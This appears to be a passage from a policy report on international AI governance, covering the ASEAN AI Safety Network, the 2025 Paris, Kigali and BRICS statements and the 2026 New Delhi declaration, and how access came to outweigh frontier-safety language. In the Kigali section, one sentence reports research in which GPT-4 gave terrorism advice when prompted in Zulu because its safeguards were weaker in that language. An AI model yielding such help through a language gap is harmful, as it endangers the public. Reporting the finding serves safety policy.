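The digital agreement is unlikely to fill this gap. Philippine trade official Allan Gepty said in SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026) that members usually treat AI as a matter of economic and technical cooperation, such as retraining workers. They will negotiate specific programmes only after the agreement takes effect.

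### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on an ASEAN AI Safety Network (AI SAFE) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten governments that adopted it, including Indonesia but not Timor-Leste, which had just joined ASEAN.

According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary by a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, the network's members will share knowledge, coordinate research and help one another develop safeguards. Participation is voluntary. The summary mentions the risks of misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity. A cyberattack made with a frontier model could count as a cross-border harm, but the summary mentions neither weapons nor loss of control,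 and it describes no role for the network in testing models. The leaders left it to their digital ministers to find a "sustainable" funding model.

Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network and will host it. Malaysia's digital ministry called the network one of the country's "Priority Economic Deliverables" for its year as ASEAN chair, according to MyDIGITAL's official statement, *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026) reported the choice of Kuala Lumpur after ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, said in Hanoi that the network would work on "capacity-building, regulatory preparedness and safeguard measures".

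The network has been slow to start. The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported in August 2025 that the network would begin its first operations by early 2026. In July 2026 ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, was still promising its formal establishment "within this year". He mentioned no budget, staff or completed work in his Shanghai speech, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026). Nine months is not a long delay for a new international body, but so far there is evidence only that ten governments were willing to announce the network.

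Kao also told the meeting that governments agreed AI "must not surpass or replace humans". This is the closest a senior ASEAN official came to raising loss of control, though the phrase could also refer to job losses. He was clearer about access, saying "every country should have an equal opportunity to develop and benefit from AI".

In the Jakarta Post opinion article *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, Phar and Li (2026) argued that Washington and Beijing's planned AI hotline would manage crises between the two powers but not save Southeast Asia from the "collateral damage of frontier tech". A regional network could at least give ASEAN's members one place to call if an attack hit several of them at once, but nobody has yet given AI SAFE that job.

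### Indonesia's policy at home

In December 2023, six weeks after the Bletchley summit, Indonesia's communication and informatics ministry issued a circular on AI ethics to companies and to public and private operators of online services. Its nine values, which do not include avoiding catastrophic risk, are inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, protection of personal data, sustainable development, and respect for intellectual property.

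In Indonesia, a circular is official guidance, not legislation, and this one created no penalties of its own. A company that mishandled personal data could still face penalties under the 2022 data protection law, whether or not it used AI.

In August 2025, the ministry opened a white paper on a national AI roadmap to public comment, along with draft ethics guidelines. The white paper's best-known proposal was a "sovereign AI fund" to pay for computing power and other needs, possibly managed by Danantara, the state investment fund. The ministry planned to give both documents legal force through presidential regulations, but President Prabowo Subianto had signed neither by the end of 2025. At that point, no binding Indonesian text dealt with catastrophic risk from AI.

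Sovereignty in the roadmap means having the money, skills and machines to build AI at home. Officials who think this way will see a frontier-safety rule partly as a question of access. Indonesia's record at the UN is consistent with this view, since it sponsored China's resolution on capacity-building from the start and the American one on safe AI only later.

Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025, but this is weak evidence of its views on frontier risk because it was also applying to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with its own AI principles. Indonesian governments have long avoided taking sides between the great powers, and joining both groups would be consistent with that.

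In January 2026 Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Malaysia and the Philippines did the same within about a week. Indonesia restored access, with conditions, after about three weeks. The block was unrelated to catastrophic risk, but it was the government's most revealing act on AI. Blocking a well-known American product annoys users and risks a quarrel with its owner, so it is stronger evidence of a government's priorities than signing a declaration.

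Indonesia could block a website and negotiate with the company over restoring access, but this would not work against an open-weight model or an attacker abroad.

In May 2026 Nezar Patria, the deputy minister who had represented Indonesia at Bletchley, put security first among AI's challenges. That brings him a little closer to the case for controlling misuse, though he did not mention biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI.

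### Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam

Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (2025) profiles each of the ten ASEAN members and Timor-Leste separately, and the countries differ enough to justify this.

Singapore is the ASEAN member most engaged with frontier risk. It has an AI safety institute, and in September 2026 it signed a call to control frontier AI and raised the subject at the UN. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026), foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan said that countries needed common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution. But as ASEAN's next chair, Singapore plans a programme closer to its neighbours' priorities. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reported that it will promote shared AI tools and make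 it easier for firms to use data across borders. Indonesia's wish to build at home could conflict with the data plan.

Malaysia has put its effort into hosting the regional network, and it presents safety as part of a competitive economy.

In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, the speaker of the Philippines' lower house, said that the country would propose a legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. Kao expects the main AI text from the Philippine year to be less ambitious, a leaders' declaration on helping small businesses grow with AI. The change may reflect ASEAN's rules more than Philippine opinion, since the speaker did not control foreign policy and a legal framework would have needed every member's agreement.

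Vietnam has gone furthest in law. Its National Assembly passed Southeast Asia's first general AI law in December 2025, and most of it took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk, much as ASEAN's guide does, but attaches legal duties to the categories. Vietnam was not at Bletchley and did not sign the Seoul statement, while Indonesia signed the statements from both summits but was still relying on a circular two years after Bletchley.

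## Paris, Kigali and Rio de Janeiro, 2025

Between February and July 2025, participants at the Paris AI Action Summit, African governments in Kigali and BRICS leaders in Rio de Janeiro each agreed a non-binding text on AI that gave access more weight than catastrophic risk but kept some language on safety. The main change from Bletchley was that governments in Paris and Kigali generally made firmer promises on development than on frontier risk. At Bletchley, governments had "resolved" to cooperate on frontier risk and only "welcomed" help for development.

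| | Paris | Kigali | Rio de Janeiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 6 July 2025 |
| Sponsors | France and India, as co-chairs | Rwanda, as host, with the Smart Africa alliance | Brazil, as BRICS chair |
| Signatories | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | 52 African states, the African Union and Smart Africa | Eleven BRICS members; Bolivia, Cuba and Malaysia also endorsed it |
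| Access | First priority is "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" | "We shall ensure" computing infrastructure in every region; a $60 billion fund | Governance should "address the needs of all countries" |
| Safety | AI's benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" | "Safeguards must be implemented to prevent harm" | Governance should "mitigate potential risks" |

### The Paris statement

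France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civilian AI and sets out six priorities. The first is accessibility. The second is AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", so safety is one of seven qualities. The other four are innovation without market concentration, the future of work, sustainability and international cooperation.

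The signatories could cite existing work on access. Nine governments had launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI to help with data, computing power, training, finance and audits. Five of the nine were from the Global South: Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

The Paris statement addresses safety in the fifth of its six paragraphs. The signatories called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments made there. At Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk and not deploy models that crossed them. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* (2026), an essay critical of large technology companies, criticizes the Paris signatories for "merely" noting these commitments, which it calls empty promises. The criticism of the signatories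 is fair, but calling the promises empty is too harsh, since Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, have published frameworks.

The only specific danger in the safety paragraph is to information integrity, which mainly concerns disinformation. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risks ready before Paris, but the statement does not mention thresholds, biological weapons or loss of control. It does not mention the *International AI Safety Report* either, although the first full edition, published the month before, covered all of these dangers.

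The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states. Eighteen are in the Global South, counted as in the table of UN sponsors:

- **Africa:** Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.
- **Latin America:** Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay.
- **Asia and the Gulf:** Cambodia, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates.

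China signed too. On the same count, which includes Singapore, nine of the eleven Global South governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration also signed in Paris, all but the Philippines and Saudi Arabia. But 33 of the 58 signatories were European, and the Global South made up a smaller share than at Bletchley. Developing countries were therefore not mainly responsible for the demotion of catastrophic risk in Paris.

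India had more influence in Paris than at Bletchley, where the smaller group that discussed model testing had excluded it. Abhishek Singh of India's electronics and IT ministry co-chaired a working group on AI governance with Henri Verdier, a French ambassador. The group, which included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, met for seven months before the summit. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that they looked for consensus on subjects including safety frameworks. India therefore helped prepare the agenda, though its role does not show which parts of the final statement it wanted.

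### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its refusal to sign the Paris statement. At the summit, Vice-President JD Vance warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", according to the Law Gazette. The statement would not have regulated any American company, so the objection may have been to its other subjects, such as sustainability, or to its support for AI governance at the UN. An objection to UN governance would fit the American vote against the UN's scientific panel a year later.

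Vance also attacked cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying in remarks quoted by DW that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". A few weeks earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a capable model free of charge. Vance was therefore warning against what might be the best alternative for a ministry that could not afford American models.

Britain gave a different reason for refusing. Twycross (2025), a government minister, told a member of the House of Lords that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign the summit's separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*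 that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Britain may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

If its explanation is honest, Britain refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the text was too weak on security, the subject it had put on the agenda at Bletchley. Governments that worried less about security did not have that reason to refuse. The statement offered the eighteen Global South signatories favourable language on access and imposed no duties on them, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they viewed catastrophic risk.

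### The Africa Declaration and the strategy behind it

Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa on 3 and 4 April. C4IR Rwanda, a technology policy centre, organised it with the ICT ministry and the World Economic Forum. The centre's event page, *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025), gives the theme as economic opportunity for Africa's workforce and cites an estimate that AI could add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy and lift 11 million people out of poverty by 2030. The programme listed the presidents of Rwanda and Togo, Kenya's prime cabinet secretary and Bosun Tijani, who had represented Nigeria at Bletchley.

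The summit ended with a declaration, which AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces in full. Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African countries that promotes digital development, helped to organise the drafting. *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa* (Omilana, 2025) reports that Rwanda's centre and Qhala, a Kenyan technology firm, also helped, with support from the Gates Foundation. The list of signatories includes all 54 African members of the UN except Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Congo was fighting rebels whom UN experts say Rwanda supports, and that conflict probably explains its absence better than any view on AI.

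Signatories promised to align national policies with the African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) lists the strategy's five aims: getting the most from AI, building capabilities, reducing risks, encouraging investment and cooperating within Africa and beyond. The strategy's priority sectors are agriculture, health, education and adaptation to climate change.

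Risk is one of five aims in the strategy. The Kigali declaration groups its commitments under seven headings (talent, data, computing infrastructure, markets, investment, governance and institutional cooperation), none of them for risk. In its firmest promises, signatories say they "shall ensure" computing infrastructure under African control and affordable access to powerful computers for universities and start-ups. They also promise to favour African suppliers when they buy AI.

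The declaration's best-known promise is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would draw on public, private and philanthropic money. Signatories did not say who would pay how much, or when. News Ghana reported in January 2026 that the fund still existed largely on paper, and noted that public debt in Africa averaged 66% of GDP in 2024.

The declaration also endorsed an Africa AI Council to coordinate policy, which Smart Africa's board formally established in November 2025, according to 35Nord's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The council's planned fund is much smaller. THD's *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé* gives the total as $2.5 billion in its headline, but the instruments it lists add up to only $1 billion. According to the same plan, Africa would need an estimated $9 billion for data centres by 2030 and $1.5 billion for the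 energy to run them.

A separate initiative by the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme aims to coordinate $1 billion a year for ten years. iAfrica's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery* reported that they were moving it from launch into delivery in October 2026. Access was the priority in Kigali, but the promised money had not arrived a year and a half later.

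### How much the Kigali text covers risk

In their commentary for Brookings, Wiaterek and colleagues called the declaration techno-optimist and judged that it devoted "comparatively less attention to systemic risk". The text mostly bears them out. Risk appears in five places:

- The preamble acknowledges AI's risks and has regard to the "foundational outcomes" of Bletchley, Seoul and Paris.
- One of the guiding principles requires safeguards to prevent harm and protect privacy, rights and the environment.
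- Signatories endorse an African scientific panel to promote research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects.
- They promise to teach citizens about the benefits and risks.
- They promise cybersecurity measures for regional data centres.

None of these provisions refers to frontier models, weapons or loss of control, and no institution has the task of testing models.

The judgment depends partly on what "systemic risk" means. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used the term for effects on society, such as job losses and the global divide in AI research, and put misuse and malfunction in separate categories. By that definition, the declaration is mainly about one systemic risk, the divide, and its gap is in how it covers misuse and loss of control. Wiaterek and colleagues meant something broader, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

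The declaration's preamble called the outcomes of the Bletchley summit "foundational". Only three of the 52 signatories, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, had attended that summit, but none of the other 49 publicly objected to the wording. Few governments would hold up a declaration over a line in its preamble, so their silence shows little more than a lack of hostility.

In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) argued that many African states still gave safety a much lower priority than growth. They proposed that the Africa AI Council set up a working group on safety, followed by a permanent task force to check that models in use met safety standards. They also cited research in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu, because its safeguards worked less well in less common languages.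 A government that cared only about access for Zulu speakers would still have reason to want this fixed. THD's account of the council's plans, published ten months later, covers finance, infrastructure and training but doesn't mention a safety task force.

### The BRICS statement

BRICS leaders met in Rio de Janeiro on 6 and 7 July and issued a separate statement on AI alongside BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025). MLex noted in *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025) that AI governance had a significant place on the group's agenda for the first time. Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa, in *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, count eleven members behind the text, including Saudi Arabia, whose formal status in the group has been unclear. D'Auria, writing for Brazil's BRICS presidency, reports that the partner countries Bolivia, Cuba and Malaysia also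 endorsed it, but does not name Nigeria, another partner. South Africa is the only state that endorsed all three 2025 texts, and it had attended neither Bletchley nor Seoul.

The BRICS leaders wanted global governance of AI "with the United Nations at its core". In the text BRICS published, they also said that it must respect sovereignty and operate under national regulatory frameworks. The UN would be the main forum, but each government would decide what to enforce at home.

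For BRICS members such as Brazil and Indonesia, sovereignty protects the right to regulate foreign companies. China has its own frontier developers, so for it sovereignty is also a reason to refuse outside inspection of them. Any future agreement to check the most dangerous models would have to overcome that objection.

Disputes over sovereignty were already affecting trade. Within weeks of the summit, the Trump administration imposed heavy tariffs on Brazil. Bot Populi attributes them to Brazil's attempts to regulate American social media platforms and to its public payment system, Pix. Washington's stated reasons also included the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, so the AI statement was at most a small part of the dispute.

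BRICS leaders also backed open-source AI and the worldwide sharing of technology and knowledge (Cardoso 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). This suits countries that adapt other people's models, as well as China, whose companies release many of those models. It conflicts with the case for restricting dangerous open models more directly than anything else in the 2025 texts. The Paris signatories had supported open models "in compliance with countries frameworks", which left room for national limits.

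The statement's opening puts safety in a long list of qualities, after development, accessibility, inclusion and data protection. The leaders give risk more weight when they call for governance that will "mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries", but they do not say there which risks they mean. The main declaration, as quoted in TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025), contains almost the same sentence. Russia, India and Iran could all accept this wording, perhaps because each could decide for itself what the risks were.

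### Brazil as host

Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024 and BRICS in 2025. Its discussions of AI at the G20 centred on information integrity, according to TV BRICS's *Brazil places AI governance at top of BRICS and G20 negotiation agenda*, which drew on the foreign ministry's account. Brazil also started an initiative with the UN and UNESCO on information integrity and climate change. At the Paris summit, Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira spoke about AI's effects on democracy, sovereignty and global governance.

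Brazil's concept note for the BRICS summit called for "fair and equitable global governance for AI" in which all nations, "not just big corporations", would have a voice. Patrick, who quoted the note in the *South China Morning Post*, added that Brazil did not want a few companies or countries to control the technology. When the leaders signed, President Lula said more bluntly that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

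These remarks are about danger as much as development. Brazilian officials feared that a few owners of AI could mislead voters and dictate terms to governments. This is a safety concern in the everyday sense and overlaps with the Bletchley Declaration's passage on disinformation, but it has little to do with engineered viruses or machines that escape control. Brazil distrusted foreign companies and rule-makers but not regulation itself, since its Senate had passed an AI bill in December 2024.

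### Rejection or a change of order

Global South governments had easy chances in 2025 to reject the claim that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and they did not take them. They did not ask France to drop the praise for Bletchley from the Paris text. The African text from Kigali mentioned the earlier summits, although no Western government had to approve it. In Rio de Janeiro, the BRICS leaders met without any Western government and still listed safety among the qualities they wanted in AI.

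Officials' remarks that year also suggest that they had different priorities, more than that they disbelieved in the risks. Togo's digital minister, Cina Lawson, described exclusion in terms of extinction, saying at a June session, "If we are not part of the conversation, we won't exist in the future" (Digital Watch, *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact the Role of International Cooperation*, 2025). She feared that AI systems would come to hold the world's knowledge and that African societies would be missing from it. At the same session, an official from the UN's telecommunications agency said 70% of people in the Global South thought AI could help development, while people in rich countries worried more about jobs and other risks. Verdier, the moderator, attributed the enthusiasm to hope, not complacency about danger.

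The texts signed in Paris and Kigali in 2025 had less detail on severe risks than the Seoul ministers' statement. The Paris signatories kept the word "safety" and the Kigali signatories called for "safeguards", but neither group repeated the ministers' examples of severe risks or their plan for thresholds. A government could therefore honour everything it signed in those two cities without examining a frontier model. This loss of detail mattered more than the order of topics, since the Bletchley Declaration had already opened with opportunities.

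France shares the responsibility for this, because it chaired the summit at which the thresholds were due and had other aims. Wiaterek and colleagues write that the Paris meeting celebrated large investments and treated regulation as a possible barrier to progress, and Bot Populi credits the meeting with $100 billion in private investment for French AI. The frontier agenda would have faded even without opposition from Kenya and Nigeria, because its sponsors had turned to other priorities.

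The plans for scientific panels kept the most emphasis on safety. In Paris, governments recommitted to the UN scientific panel, whose remit includes risk. The African panel endorsed in Kigali would also study risk. Neither the Paris nor the Kigali text requires the experts to study frontier models, so they will study catastrophic risk only if they choose to.

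## The India AI Impact Summit, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit in the series in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first held in a developing country, and the hosts wanted to discuss who gets to use AI and for what. By 24 February, 89 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, about 50% more than had signed in Paris. Both the United States and China endorsed it. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm".

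### From safety to impact

The summits had dropped "safety" from their titles before India took over. Britain's AI Safety Summit was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 and then France's AI Action Summit. India replaced "action" with "impact", but it changed the meeting itself much more. Britain's summit at Bletchley had been a closed event for 28 countries and some invited guests. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls the New Delhi summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" and puts attendance at 300,000. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, puts it at about 600,000.

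The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's briefing for businesses, reports that the trade show attracted investment commitments of more than $250 billion. Two Indian conglomerates pledged most of this, Reliance ($110 billion over seven years) and Adani ($100 billion). As a host trying to fill data centres, India has a commercial reason to prefer "impact" to "safety".

The organisers arranged the programme into three themes, called sutras, and seven working groups, called chakras. The themes were people, planet and progress. The working groups covered human capital, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience and efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Frontier risk had been the reason for the Bletchley summit, but in India none of the themes was about danger and only one working group covered safety.

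### What Indian officials said

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, gave the government's reasons in terms of access, saying Prime Minister Narendra Modi's vision was to "democratise" AI, "deploy it at scale, and make it accessible to all" (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). Brookings reports that S. Krishnan, his ministry's top civil servant, described the summit's open doors as a deliberate effort to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI.

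In the same speech, Vaishnaw said that once people had harnessed AI's benefits they must also find "collective solutions for mitigating risks", with human safety and dignity at the heart of AI. Taken literally, this puts benefits before risk mitigation. That order can work for problems that a government can correct later, such as a biased loan system, but it works badly for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the safeguards would have to be in place before the harm. He was giving a welcoming speech, though, and may not have meant the sequence so strictly.

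This was the softer version of the objection that extinction risk distracts from development. Indian officials wanted a different subject to come first, and hosting the summit let them choose it, but they did not call frontier risk a fiction or a Western trick. Vaishnaw presented India's choice as leadership on behalf of others. When he announced the companies' pledges, he said India was at the forefront of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance" that would weigh fairness and practical results alongside innovation (DT Next, 2026).

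None of these remarks explains why the word "safety" disappeared from the final text. They also differ in tone from what India said in 2023, when Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister in the same ministry, told the Bletchley plenary that governments had let innovation run ahead of regulation. In New Delhi, India signed a partnership with the United States in which, according to The Asia Group, both sides pledged to regulate in ways that put growth ahead of restriction. That bilateral pledge is better evidence of India's current policy than a declaration that 91 parties had to accept.

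India also had its own AI industry to promote. At the summit, the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI launched a 105-billion-parameter model that supports 22 Indian languages. The government previewed a plan to double national computing power within six months by buying 20,000 advanced chips. Wider access to AI resources would suit the countries that lack them, as well as a country like India that hopes to sell AI to them.

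### The New Delhi Declaration, pillar by pillar

The declaration has a short preamble, seven pillars that match the working groups, and a conclusion. The table follows the order of the text in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026).

| Pillar | What the signatories recognised | Voluntary initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | All countries need affordable connectivity and access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
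| Economic growth and social good | Wide use of AI could drive development, and open-source applications can help "where appropriate" | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation all matter | Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
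| Science | Scientists in many countries lack the infrastructure to use AI in research | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | AI can widen access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging lessons and practices |
| Human capital | People need AI skills, from basic literacy to the training of public officials | Guiding principles on reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
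| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI is making growing demands on energy and natural resources | Guiding principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a text of about two and a half pages. Signatories mostly "take note of" the initiatives, a phrase that in UN practice expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Their firmest language is on energy, where they recognise that the principles on efficient AI "would guide us", but they accepted no target.

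A government could therefore endorse the declaration without joining any initiative. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is the initiative closest to what developing countries have asked for since Bletchley, because it promotes access to basic AI resources and locally useful innovation. Yet Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, just over a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration.

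The declaration also has little on funding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global AI fund in his New Delhi speech, according to The Asia Group. The signatories did not mention a fund, although they called access to AI resources critical for all countries. African governments in Kigali had named a sum, though very little of it has arrived.

The Global AI Impact Commons is the most practical of the seven pillars' initiatives. If Nepal's health ministry wanted software to read chest X-rays in clinics with no radiologist, for example, it could look up a system that worked in rural India, see how the clinics there introduced it, and adapt it. The ministry would then face the harder work of paying for the equipment, training the nurses and checking that the software works on Nepali patients. Carnegie India's scholars ask whether the platform will become another well-meant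 international scheme that few people use.

### The security sentences beside Bletchley's

Two sentences in the third pillar, and a third on the Trusted AI Commons, contain everything the declaration has on danger.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "potential security aspects", which signatories want to understand better |
| Systems | Frontier AI models | AI systems in general |
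| Causes | Intentional misuse, and problems of control and alignment with human intent | None given |
| Special concerns | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | None given |
| Developers' part | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Next step | Shared scientific evidence and national policies based on risk | A shared store of technical tools |

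Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four summits' main texts. They found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in the leaders' declaration at Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. Counting words is a crude method, but the largest drop came at the summit France hosted. The Paris signatories still called the Bletchley and Seoul summits essential to cooperation on safety. The New Delhi signatories did not mention any earlier summit, so their text, like the Paris one, left out the Seoul ministers' plan to set thresholds for severe risks.

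The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the pillar in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". Governments had seen, and perhaps accepted, this change before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to member states' delegations on 10 February, contains the same pillar word for word and otherwise differs from the adopted text only in spelling, grammar and punctuation. The leaders who gathered in New Delhi on 19 February therefore did not negotiate the substance.

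It is unclear who asked for "secure". Singh and colleagues recount that Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and that the United States turned its own institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both governments would have found "secure" easier to sign than "safe". India may have chosen the word for that reason, or it may equally have preferred it for its own purposes.

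Carnegie India's essay on safety argues that India broadened the earlier focus to include AI's security implications. That is generous to India, because the Bletchley signatories had already expressed special concern about cyberattacks and biotechnology, which are security problems, and the New Delhi text mentions neither. "Security in AI systems" could mean only protecting a model from hackers, the narrow meaning that ASEAN's 2024 guide gave the word "security". A government worried about AI-assisted attacks on its banks would find less to cite in the New Delhi text than in the Bletchley one.

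The working group went further than the declaration. Singh and colleagues report that it proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository to help Global South countries test, evaluate and deploy AI systems. The Trusted AI Commons in the declaration looks like the same proposal with "safety" dropped from the name. Shared tests would help a ministry that cannot write its own, but the declaration does not specify whether any of them would cover dangerous capabilities.

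### Who endorsed it, and when

The published totals differ because governments kept joining. On 21 February Vaishnaw said that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances small farmers. On 24 February IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91 endorsements, 89 of them from countries.

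Many commentators used the figure of 89, which comes from the days in between. The Indian embassy's list has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not the two Central American countries. At the end of April, Singh and colleagues gave 92 as the total in one essay and as the number of countries alone in another. The latest total for which the names are clear is 91.

The next table shows how many of those endorsers came from the Global South, counted in the same way as the sponsors of the 2024 UN resolutions. The count excludes the Pacific islands, and so omits Fiji, which also endorsed.

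| Region | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 12 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 7 | 19 |
| Total | 18 of 58 countries | 43 of 89 countries |

The India summit therefore more than doubled the number of Global South endorsers and raised their share from under a third to nearly half. Much of the increase came from South Asia, where Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka all signed. Pakistan did not sign, which is unsurprising given that it and India fought in May 2025.

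Only 12 of Africa's 54 states endorsed the text, though 52 had signed the declaration in Kigali the year before. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya endorsed it, but Nigeria and South Africa did not. Both had signed in Paris, and South Africa had endorsed all three of the main 2025 texts on AI, each of which put development first. They probably did not object to a declaration on access, so slow clearance or a missed deadline is a more likely explanation. Malaysia, which was setting up ASEAN's AI safety network, and Vietnam, which had just passed an AI law, did not endorse the text either.

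Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A text acceptable to all six governments requires very little of any of them. Of the eleven Global South states that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, counting Singapore, ten also endorsed this one. Their endorsement is not evidence that they had changed their minds about catastrophic risk, because the New Delhi text makes no claim about it.

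### Why the United States and Britain signed

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. Brookings suggests that the declaration's repeated references to voluntary and non-binding frameworks made this possible, and that the administration may be open to soft cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

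That explanation is probably right but incomplete, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The difference in content is more persuasive. The Paris signatories had recommitted to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the New Delhi text does not mention. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in the same month. The New Delhi signatories also promised to respect national sovereignty, and they praised policies that "enable innovation", which was close to what Vice-President JD Vance had demanded in Paris. The United States could therefore sign this text without contradicting its earlier statements.

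The United States also had something to gain from pleasing India, the summit's host. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to reduce dependence on China for chips, critical minerals and AI infrastructure. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes this as a significant warming of relations after friction over India's purchases of Russian oil. The Asia Group thinks India is hedging, since it has separate mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia.

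The American delegation was also selling technology. Kratsios presented American chips, cloud services and models as the way for independent nations to gain "strategic autonomy". The American AI Exports Program, which he promoted in New Delhi, offers partners a way to build their own systems on American technology while keeping sensitive data at home. The pitch borrows the language of sovereignty that BRICS leaders had used in Rio de Janeiro, but it leaves the buyer dependent on an American supplier and on whatever export rules Washington adopts next.

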